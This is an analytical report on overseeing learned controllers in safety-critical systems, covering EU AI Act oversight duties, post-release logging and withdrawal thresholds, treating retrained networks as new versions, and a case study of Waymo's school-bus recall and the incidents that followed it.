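UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. The new rules would apply to automated driving more generally. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale under the UN's system, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards.

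The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, water, gas or heating. The recitals, which explain the law, describe safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, so it is debatable whether a learned controller that runs part of a grid in normal operation counts as one. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under separate EU laws.

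For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risk, autonomy and context. A person must be able to intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. People don't have to approve every action, so this requirement is easier to apply to a fast controller than the human in the loop that CISA and its partners prefer. For a battery controller that acts within a second, people could set its limits and have a button that starts the fallback. A button that only disconnected the batteries might fail the requirement, because losing them could destabilise the grid.

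These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" package of November 2025 included a delay for critical infrastructure until December 2027 at the latest.

### Logs, withdrawal limits and retraining

The safety case remains valid only while its assumptions hold, so the company has to keep checking them after release. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, shows how much information an investigator needs. For each incident, the agency asked for:

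- the exact software version and whether the car was working normally;
- the time of any request for remote help, with video of the help given;
- video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation until 30 seconds after it;
- a synchronised display of the car's planned path and its predictions of what others would do.

Video and speed data alone would show that a car moved off, but not that it had wrongly predicted another vehicle's movement. The car that is following another should also log each command before and after the shield, because comparing the two shows how often the network depends on the shield.

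The company should decide before release which results will make it withdraw the controller, because after release it has a financial reason to delay. Suppose the safety case assumes that the shield has to stop one dangerous command per 1,000 hours. A fleet driving 2,000 hours a day should then have about two such events a day. Seven or more in a day would happen by chance less than twice a year, so the company could reasonably restrict the fleet and investigate when it sees seven. For an act that the specification prohibits outright, one event may be enough reason to stop operation in similar places.

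Operators also need a rule for when to resume using a controller they have restricted. After its cars entered closed freeway lanes in May 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes. According to NHTSA, it began to resume freeway driving nine days after it started installing new software. The failures returned that autumn.

Retraining changes the controller even if nobody edits the code. The company should therefore freeze the deployed network and treat a retrained one as a new version. Before release, the new version should pass the old tests and a replay of every past incident. The company should also keep the previous version ready in case it has to switch back.

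When the network changes, proofs about an unchanged shield still hold, but road statistics for the old network become much weaker evidence. In a related distinction, the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, but not after changes that the provider planned and the first assessment covered.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

An update to one part of a system can activate a fault in another part that has not changed. Waymo's software had long included a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on too soon.

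Testing the new predictions alone might not have revealed the danger, because it came from how an older rule used them. A regression test would have needed to include a stopped bus and run long enough for the car to start moving again.

Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). Waymo installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported no collisions.

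The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that cannot explain a further incident on 1 December, which the district reported to Reuters (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article).

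The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours until it had a reliable fix, and Waymo refused. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes a district official comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers, who tend not to reoffend after a ticket. In December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in a car park. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

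An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. A Waymo car had stopped correctly for a bus that was loading pupils, then prompted a worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

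The November correction could have worked as intended and still not prevented this. It stopped the car from prioritising clearing the way, but a person could still cause the car to reverse a correct decision. A better rule would keep the car stationary whenever its sensors detected flashing lights, unless a second check confirmed the worker's answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA's filing says that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total is confidential in the filing.

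A query does not establish that the remedy failed. The higher number of incidents after the remedy shows that the hazard remained, but not necessarily that the rate rose, because that period was much longer than the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the installation. Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March is encouraging but incomplete, because those months include the summer holidays and a citation depends on a camera or an officer recording the violation.

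An assessor judging the repair needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in its December letter. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). That figure may include buses that were moving.

If the faulty version drove past one stopped bus in 1,000, a test with 200 encounters would have only an 18% chance of exposing the fault, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the new version had fixed it. Engineers should first replay the recorded incidents in simulation, where the old software should fail and the new software should remain stopped. They should then vary the type of bus, the direction of approach and the remote worker's answer. Showing on the road that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its old value would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks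 at 3,000 encounters a week.

Suspending the service during school hours protects children, but it also stops Waymo from counting how often its cars try to pass a school bus. Waymo could protect children and keep counting by sending cars out at those times with a trained driver on board. A driver can realistically intervene in this case, because the car has already slowed or stopped and the driver can keep a foot on the brake. The count should include every attempt to pass a bus, whether it was caused by the old fault, a new one or a remote worker's mistake.
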